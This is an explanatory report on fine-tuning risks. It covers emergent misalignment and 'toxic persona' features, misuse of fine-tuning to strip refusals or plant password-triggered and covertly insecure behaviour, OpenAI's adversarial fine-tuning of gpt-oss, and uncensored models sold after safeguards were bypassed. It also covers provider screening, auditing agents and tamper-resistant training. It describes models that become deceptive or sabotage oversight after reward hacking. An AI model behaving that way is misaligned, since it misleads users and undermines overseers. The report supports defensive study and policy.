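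To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, then tested the features that had grown most by strengthening or weakening them. One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features with a similar effect were related to sarcasm.

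One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the training loss by making the model act more like a character who would give such advice. That character also has views on other subjects, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. Some of the fine-tuned reasoning models referred to another identity, such as a "bad boy persona", while working out their answers.

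Work in 2026 has mostly supported the idea that existing characters matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features raised misalignment in unaltered models to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

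*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that represented personas, then removed those directions throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none in 2,100 samples. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, also produced misaligned answers. These results are strong evidence that the directions help cause misalignment, at least in the models tested.

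Fine-tuning may instead damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) develops this account and proposes an experiment to distinguish it from a shift towards a bad character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its portrayals of other characters, then check whether the assistant still became malicious. If it did, the shift alone would be enough to cause misalignment.

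Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to some questions than to others. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so the pattern comes partly from the starting model.

### Could emergent misalignment happen by accident?

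Most of these experiments used only bad examples, and few customers would assemble such a dataset by mistake. Wang and colleagues measured how much bad data it takes by mixing correct and incorrect examples in a set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5%, when ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. A company with a badly flawed collection of advice could conceivably reach the 25% that caused misalignment with health advice, but occasional errors probably wouldn't cause obvious misalignment.

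Much of the evidence also comes from examples that language models wrote. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on incorrect data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They also found that a few steps of training on harmless human-written data could make GPT-4o mildly incoherent and misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises existing tests for mixing up such effects. It compares each fine-tuned model with its starting model and with a version trained on matching harmless data, and it measures lost ability separately. Without these checks, a test may count a loss of skill, or a fault the starting model already had, as emergent misalignment.

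Training data that looks harmless can still damage a model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used insecure code to make a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though checking each example by eye would not have revealed anything wrong.

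A developer is more likely to accidentally build an RFT grader that a model can cheat. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models showed no misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active.

In the one case where Wang and colleagues tried to reverse emergent misalignment, they needed few examples. They started with a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained above its original level after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice was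 still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

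## What misuse does fine-tuning access make possible?

People can misuse fine-tuning to make a model answer requests it normally refuses, teach it skills it lacks for a harmful purpose, or make it mislead the people who later use it. Hosted fine-tuning and open weights both allow all three, but they leave different safeguards in place afterwards.

### Refused answers

The misuse that takes the least effort is removing a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this with ten harmful examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The provider's filters and account monitoring still apply after such fine-tuning. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers of open-weight models lose both safeguards permanently.

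Some open-weight models have few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### New skills

Adding skill is harder because reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. A hostile user therefore needs good examples or a grader that gives credit for partial progress, and for dangerous subjects both usually require an expert. A hosted service also limits the user to the provider's training methods, while a user with open weights is limited only by their data, expertise and computing budget.

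A provider can inspect the training data for a hosted fine-tuning job, but the data may look legitimate. As Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a dangerous skill can be a by-product of training for general science or for cybersecurity, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The provider's filters on later requests may therefore protect better than its checks on the training data.

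### Models that mislead their users

The third kind of misuse harms the model's own users. In experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to behave differently when the prompt contained a password, and Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Somebody could use these techniques to fine-tune a hosted model and build it into an app, or to alter an open-weight model and publish the copy as if it were an ordinary improvement.

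Filters for dangerous requests don't help much here, because the users' requests are innocent and a flawed program or a biased recommendation looks like a normal answer. A hosting provider can test the fine-tuned model, although a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions may pass. The provider can also withdraw the model if someone discovers the problem. If the model is open-weight, a website can delete the altered file but not the copies people have already downloaded.

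### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public evidence on the first two kinds of misuse comes from OpenAI, which fine-tuned a model for dangerous work before releasing its weights in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was inadequate because a determined attacker would change the model first.

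OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, cover three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the High level there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

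OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. One round of training brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and used data that drew on experts' knowledge. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They didn't release any of the resulting models.

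Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The original model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for this task.

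The researchers compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, their stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level in biology, but had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

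The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original model had never refused a cybersecurity task, so training could not help by removing refusals. Web searches produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, struggling with tools and giving up too early.

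Supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate set-ups added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that pass@k on the professional challenges would reach 75% after 367 attempts. They think making so many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared in biology, though often by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one test and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on another. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model did about as well as gpt-oss did before it was fine-tuned.

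According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. Its Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either area, even with this training. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

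### What the study leaves open about stronger models

The study shows that a well-equipped team could not make one mid-2025 model very dangerous by these methods. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the danger even for that model. Their datasets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests also measured harmless skills that an attacker would need rather than the ability to cause harm.

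The gpt-oss results are weaker evidence about later models. Fine-tuning for cybersecurity failed largely because gpt-oss was poor at long tasks in general. A model that handles long tasks well might gain much more from the same training, or might be dangerous without it. By July 2026, AISI was testing models on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the progress of Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI did no special training and says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

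The study also didn't test malicious fine-tuning of a leading closed model through a hosted service. The o3 comparison shows what that model could do without refusals, but not after extra training in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

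### The marginal-risk argument

In deciding to release gpt-oss, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. The same reasoning can be used against limits on hosted fine-tuning:

1. A form of access is dangerous only to the extent that it lets people do harm they couldn't otherwise do.
2. People can already download an open-weight model about as capable as the hosted one and retrain it.
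3. A hostile user would find the downloaded model about as useful as the hosted one.
4. Closing hosted fine-tuning would therefore prevent little harm, while legitimate customers would lose a useful service.

The claim about usefulness is fairly strong, since nobody monitors a downloaded model and it can be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But a hosted service supplies the hardware and does the training, which helps someone who has neither the equipment nor the expertise. That person is also less likely to know how to evade the provider's checks.

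The premise that only added harm counts is more doubtful. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model two points more capable than the last on some dangerous skill. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the level by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own method and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

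OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Partway through the work, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. Those releases lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

Whether comparable open-weight models exist depends on which model the provider offers for fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss matched o4-mini, the only model in OpenAI's RFT service, on general benchmarks and biology tests. So from August 2025, anyone could download a model about as good as the one OpenAI let only verified customers fine-tune. The argument from open-weight models is strong in cases like this, but weaker when a provider considers opening its best model to fine-tuning, because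 the strongest closed models are still ahead of open-weight ones.

### How far ahead are closed models?

Closed models lead open-weight models in general ability by only a few months. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights were released, and about three months behind a month later, in December 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Those matter less here, since customers can't fine-tune unreleased models. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*.

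Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are available. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

Closed models have a longer lead in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in October 2026, and that closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has since held roughly steady,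 because Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. These figures come from different tests and models, so they don't establish exactly how much longer the cyber gap is.

A model that is only a few months behind on general benchmarks can also be much weaker at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on general benchmarks when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of its hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

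The claim that comparable open-weight models already exist is therefore false for the newest closed models, but it becomes true within months. If a provider let customers fine-tune its best model on release day, hostile users who got past its checks could use capabilities that no open-weight model yet matched. Restricting fine-tuning of that model would protect the public for several months, but very little once it was a year old.

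The value of those months is disputed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the time is valuable. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and its weights were public. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly adds to what attackers can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too.

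*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is less alarmed. Early in October, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been public from April. He expected such models to speed up existing trouble rather than create a new level of danger. A wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed later that month. Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

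One of his reasons is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. His point is reasonable for that example, but the low price suggests that a step that used to require scarce expertise is becoming cheap.

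### Documented misuse

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 provide much stronger evidence that people supply models without safeguards than that criminals have caused harm with fine-tuned models. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The platform took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. The count does not show how people used the models, and it covers all methods of removing safeguards, not only fine-tuning. Ordinary companies also make some uncensored models. Wallace and colleagues mention one that the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1.

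Criminals can also buy access to uncensored models. The security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus on a hacking forum, where the seller offered it as an alternative to evading the safeguards of ChatGPT and Claude. Markovic reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) that it could generate malware. A service like this might run on a fine-tuned model, an open-weight model that already refuses little, or somebody else's hosted model.

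Another service, Kriminal.ai, advertised a chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails" to cybercriminals. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling Grok, xAI's hosted model (Todd, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, August 2026). The sellers were getting around Grok's safeguards through its normal interface, so limits on fine-tuning would not have stopped them.

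Few cases of harm from fine-tuned models have been documented, but that is weak evidence that such harm is rare. A criminal who runs a retrained model on private hardware leaves no account for a provider to investigate, and investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of malware or a phishing email. The most serious harms may not have happened yet. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a first major attack of this kind as still to come, and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

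## How do providers check fine-tuning jobs and customers?

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can ask who the customer is, screen the training data, test the finished model before releasing it, and monitor how people use it afterwards. Suppose a business with an existing OpenAI account wants to train GPT-4.1 mini to sort its support tickets. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, have both published the steps such a job goes through.

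### Checking the customer

OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't mention an identity check, but its reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) service required one. OpenAI's notice *Fine-tuning updates* opened RFT on o4-mini to verified organisations. *openai now has an rl api which is broadly accessible* reports that its author submitted photos of their ID and face, which OpenAI accepted immediately.

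OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes rules that, as of November 2026, apply to a range of products. OpenAI may verify the business, a person, or both. A business gives its legal name, address and accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. It may also have to supply a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the business for risk. A person needs an original, unexpired government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one organisation. Nobody can manually override a failed result, and OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions. A customer who fails keeps their existing access.

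Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. They reveal much less about what the customer plans to do. A passport doesn't show whether a biology dataset is for a university course or a weapon, and when approval is immediate, nobody has much time to ask.

Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to a small group of users in a private beta on 1 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Early users included Stanford University and the AI safety lab Redwood Research, while other developers joined a waitlist. The company dropped the waitlist on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). In its own announcement, *Tinker*, Thinking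 Machines Lab wrote that "everybody can use Tinker now" and didn't mention any new check on users.

Since then the company's published controls have mostly been contractual. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, dated January 2026, require accurate account details and forbid customers from hiding their identity or using the service to harm anyone. The company has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' data and activity, automatically or manually. It can suspend an account immediately if the customer breaks the rules or poses a security risk. The terms don't commit the company to screening every dataset or testing every finished model, so outsiders can't tell from them how much checking it does.

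Tinker also lets customers download the weights of many models they have fine-tuned, and the company can't monitor a model once it runs on someone else's hardware. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab added a *Model Acceptable Use Policy* for its own models, which forbids removing their built-in safety measures to produce prohibited content. Breaking such a rule gives the company grounds to close an account, but only if someone notices the breach.

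Light checks on Tinker probably matter less than they would on a service for closed models, because most of its starting models have public weights. Thinking Machines Lab may be more selective with stronger models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes opening access to capable models in stages, which could include fine-tuning by vetted defenders before any release of the weights.

### From the training file to the finished model

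OpenAI's software screens the ticket business's uploaded examples before training starts. If the file fails, the customer gets a message giving two possible reasons: too many examples break OpenAI's usage policies, or the file is an attempt to make the model produce outputs that would break them. A customer quotes this message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The message doesn't specify which reason applies or which examples caused the problem.

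If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then tests it in 13 categories:

- threatening harassment
- hate, and hate that includes threats of violence
- instructions for illicit acts
- encouragement of self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- propaganda
- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data
- advice that breaks OpenAI's policies

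Each category has its own pass threshold, which OpenAI doesn't give in its guide. If too many of the tested examples fail in even one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. The customer gets a message naming the failed categories and can look up more detail in the job's record. OpenAI suggests using its published rules for model behaviour to find areas where the training data needs more examples. It also tells customers to run their own tests, since a model can pass all 13 categories and still be unsuitable for a particular business.

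RFT jobs go through similar steps. According to the Alignment Forum post, OpenAI moderates them by default and tests the finished model against its usage policies. The smallest job described there took two hours, although training alone should have taken about 20 minutes. Checking the data, starting up and running the final tests accounted for the rest.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar pair of checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Azure. Before training, Microsoft's software checks the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which kinds it found. Microsoft was still fine-tuning the two GPT-4o models for existing customers in 2026, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o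 and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

After training, Microsoft's software simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the answers contain the same four kinds of harm. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model but again learns which kinds of harm caused the failure. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have arranged looser content filters for their ordinary use of Azure. The service keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable", and doesn't store training data for the evaluation.

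Microsoft lists stopping deliberate misuse among its reasons for the checks, but they may be better at catching accidents. A business that has unknowingly included abusive customer messages in its training data will probably fail the data check, find out why and remove them. Which accidents the checks catch also depends on the categories they cover. Azure's four kinds of harm do not include malware or fraud, two of the areas in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests most often after training on harmless data. OpenAI's category for illicit acts should at least partly cover both.

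### Monitoring the model in use

Once a model is in use on Azure, Microsoft runs its own content filters and abuse detection models alongside it (Microsoft, *Transparency note*).

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a more detailed process for GPT-5 and later models. Classifiers sort requests by risk. If a customer repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. The process currently focuses on suspicious biological and chemical requests.

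An app can attach an anonymous identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole business. This would protect the ticket business if a member of the public typed dangerous requests into its support form. But the identifiers are optional, and a blocked person can return under a new one unless the business prevents it. OpenAI also can't currently unblock an identifier, so a user's account that is blocked by mistake stays blocked.

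It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuned models. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all of them, but the process it describes is for GPT-5 and later models, and its SFT guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI may therefore monitor the ticket business's model differently.

### Auditing the data and the model together

Checking examples one at a time can miss harm in the dataset as a whole. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that attackers could defeat existing defences.

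In October 2025 Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, proposed having an AI agent investigate the whole job before the provider releases the model. Their agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. It could use several tools, in any order:

- It could read individual training examples, or get a summary of the full dataset that other models had written.
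- It could put the same question to the starting model and the fine-tuned model, and compare the answers.
- It could run a standard safety test, the same 330 harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used, or adapt that test to whatever it had found in the data.
- It could write and run short programs.

A typical audit lasted about 20 turns. The agent then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its evidence. The provider chooses a cut-off and treats any job at or above it as harmful. The main advantage over separate checks is that the agent can spot a possible problem in the data and then test the model for it. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original also helps the agent identify which behaviour the fine-tuning introduced.

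The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from harmful jobs of kinds described in earlier research, all of which had got past the existing checks. The other five came from harmless jobs, including the Alpaca instructions, questions about proteins, and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. They audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of harmful-job audits that the agent flagged when the cut-off was set to limit false alarms to at most 0%, 1% or 5% of harmless-job audits.

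| Tools | Detected at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, both models and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus running programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

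With access to all the tools, the agent caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it caught each of the eight kinds of harmful job at least once. The standard safety test alone caught 19.4%. That test is the closest of these methods to what providers run on finished models, so letting an agent follow up on the data seems an improvement.

The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm limit is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools. The limit therefore allows only one false alarm, and a single unlucky score can greatly change the result. That probably explains why detection at 1% jumped from 4.2% to 56.2% when the agent could also run programs, while detection at 5% hardly changed. One false alarm in 100 audits is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The 100 audits covered only five different jobs, and a provider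 would see a much wider range of harmless data.

Detection improved when the researchers ran ten separate audits and had another agent read the conclusions, check the audit records where necessary and investigate further. Using only the training examples and the two models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. It uses more than ten times as much computing, which matters if most jobs are small.

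Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often get past the auditor. They expect some attackers to design data that the auditor can't understand or that distracts it, though their own attempts to distract it failed. They tested only SFT. For an RFT job, an auditor would have to work out what the customer's grader rewards. A stronger model might do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. Given only the examples and the two models, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, while OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%.

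### Looking for traces in the weights

A provider can also examine the model's weights, which the 2025 agent couldn't do. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores a job by how training changed the weights, using a bank of reference models as a guide. The study reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. When 5% of the training taught the model to comply with harmful requests, the average AUROC across four starting models was 0.995, and at 10% it was 1.000.

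The researchers also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, in the same order and with the same settings, changing only whether the model learned to comply with the harmful requests or refuse them. The method still told the models apart, with an AUROC of 0.998 at the 5% level, so it can't simply be detecting dangerous topics. This could help a business that trains a model to refuse abusive messages, since a filter that reads only the prompts might reject its data.

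The 2025 agent's AUROC was 0.811 with all its tools, but the two studies used different harmful jobs, so the gap doesn't measure progress. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate. In the study by Egler and colleagues, the agent had a higher AUROC when it read only the training examples (0.849) than when it used every tool (0.811). But with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, it caught 23.1% of harmful jobs by reading only the examples and 56.2% by using every tool. A provider that checks thousands of jobs needs to know the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

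*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a way for an auditor with less access to detect fine-tuning that has planted biased content in a model's answers on one task. In the main version, the auditor doesn't see the training data or the weights, but can query both the fine-tuned model and its starting model and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The auditor starts with a broad list of tasks, works out which one somebody has tampered with, then looks for the biased answers. A company that buys a fine-tuned model from someone else could in principle use such a method if it could also query the starting model.

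### The cost of false alarms

The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* tried to train GPT-4.1 mini and several related models, but OpenAI rejected the file as unsafe each time, even though the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer also ran every example through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and the model flagged none of them. Another customer in the thread complained that they had spent time and money on a dataset and OpenAI then blocked the same data a month later.

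Jobs have also failed after training. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on the forum, a customer trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, but the finished model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. The repeated job's failure and the update make a fault in the testing more likely than a fault in the data.

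These are customers' own descriptions of their data, and two forum threads can't show how often such failures happen. Earlier research suggests two possible causes. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores vary between training runs on the same data, so a model near a threshold might pass once and fail the next time. An automated judge might also wrongly mark the ticket model's one-word answers as unsafe, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw with single-letter answers.

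Some apparent false alarms correctly detect that training has made a model less safe, even though the customer meant no harm. Egler and colleagues labelled each job by its purpose, so they counted high scores for harmless jobs as false alarms. Their agent sometimes gave these scores because the training had weakened the model's refusals. The Kashmiri model, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were rarely useful. A provider that wants to keep unsafe models off its servers should block a badly weakened model whatever the customer intended. If it also wants to ban malicious customers, it needs separate evidence of intent.

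False alarms become a bigger problem when abuse is rare. A hypothetical provider might handle 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, 100 of them malicious, with an auditor that catches 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The auditor would catch about 56 malicious jobs and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 56 | 44 | 100 |
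| Harmless jobs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,055 | 98,945 | 100,000 |

Only 56 of the 1,055 alarms, or about 5%, point to a malicious job. In general, if b is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Catching more malicious jobs would barely reduce the share of this provider's alarms that are false. Even if the auditor caught all 100 malicious jobs, 91% of its alarms would still be false. Flagging fewer harmless jobs would help much more, but the auditor would have to cut the share it flags from 1% to about 0.06% for even half of its alarms to be right. A test with 100 audits of harmless jobs can't establish a rate that low.

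The 44 missed jobs may also understate the risk, because a blocked customer can try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a customer who made three attempts would get at least one past the auditor 82% of the time. Suspending an account after the first alarm would prevent this, but at the invented provider it would also suspend almost a thousand innocent customers a year. Identity checks help because they make it harder to open new accounts while the provider investigates the first alarm.

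A provider can instead treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. Reviewing 1,055 jobs by hand is far more practical than reviewing 100,000, but it means that employees read some customers' private data. An automated second check would avoid that. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 32 malicious and 10 harmless jobs would still be flagged, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the provider would catch only about 32 of the 100 malicious jobs, down from 56. In practice, the second check would probably clear fewer harmless jobs, because a harmless dataset that looks suspicious to one auditor is likely to look suspicious to another.

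## Can safeguards be built to survive further training?

Screening customers and their data misses some harmful fine-tuning jobs, and even harmless data can weaken refusals, so developers have also tried to build safeguards that later training can't easily remove. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 2026) sort these defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. They tested representative methods under the same conditions and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another.

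The choice of defence depends largely on who runs the training. A host that trains a model for a customer can mix safety examples into the customer's data, add a penalty that preserves refusals, or repair the finished model before releasing it to the customer. The customer can't switch these measures off. A publisher of open weights can't control training after release, and anyone who wants to remove the safeguards will leave these measures out, so the publisher has to build the whole defence into the weights beforehand. Well-meaning users of an open-weight model can still use the host's methods to avoid damaging the safeguards by accident.

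### Tamper-resistant training

Most early attempts to protect open weights started from a finished model. In one approach, the training software repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this method to safeguards that restrict dangerous knowledge and to those that make the model refuse harmful requests, and presented it as the first to withstand the study's tests.

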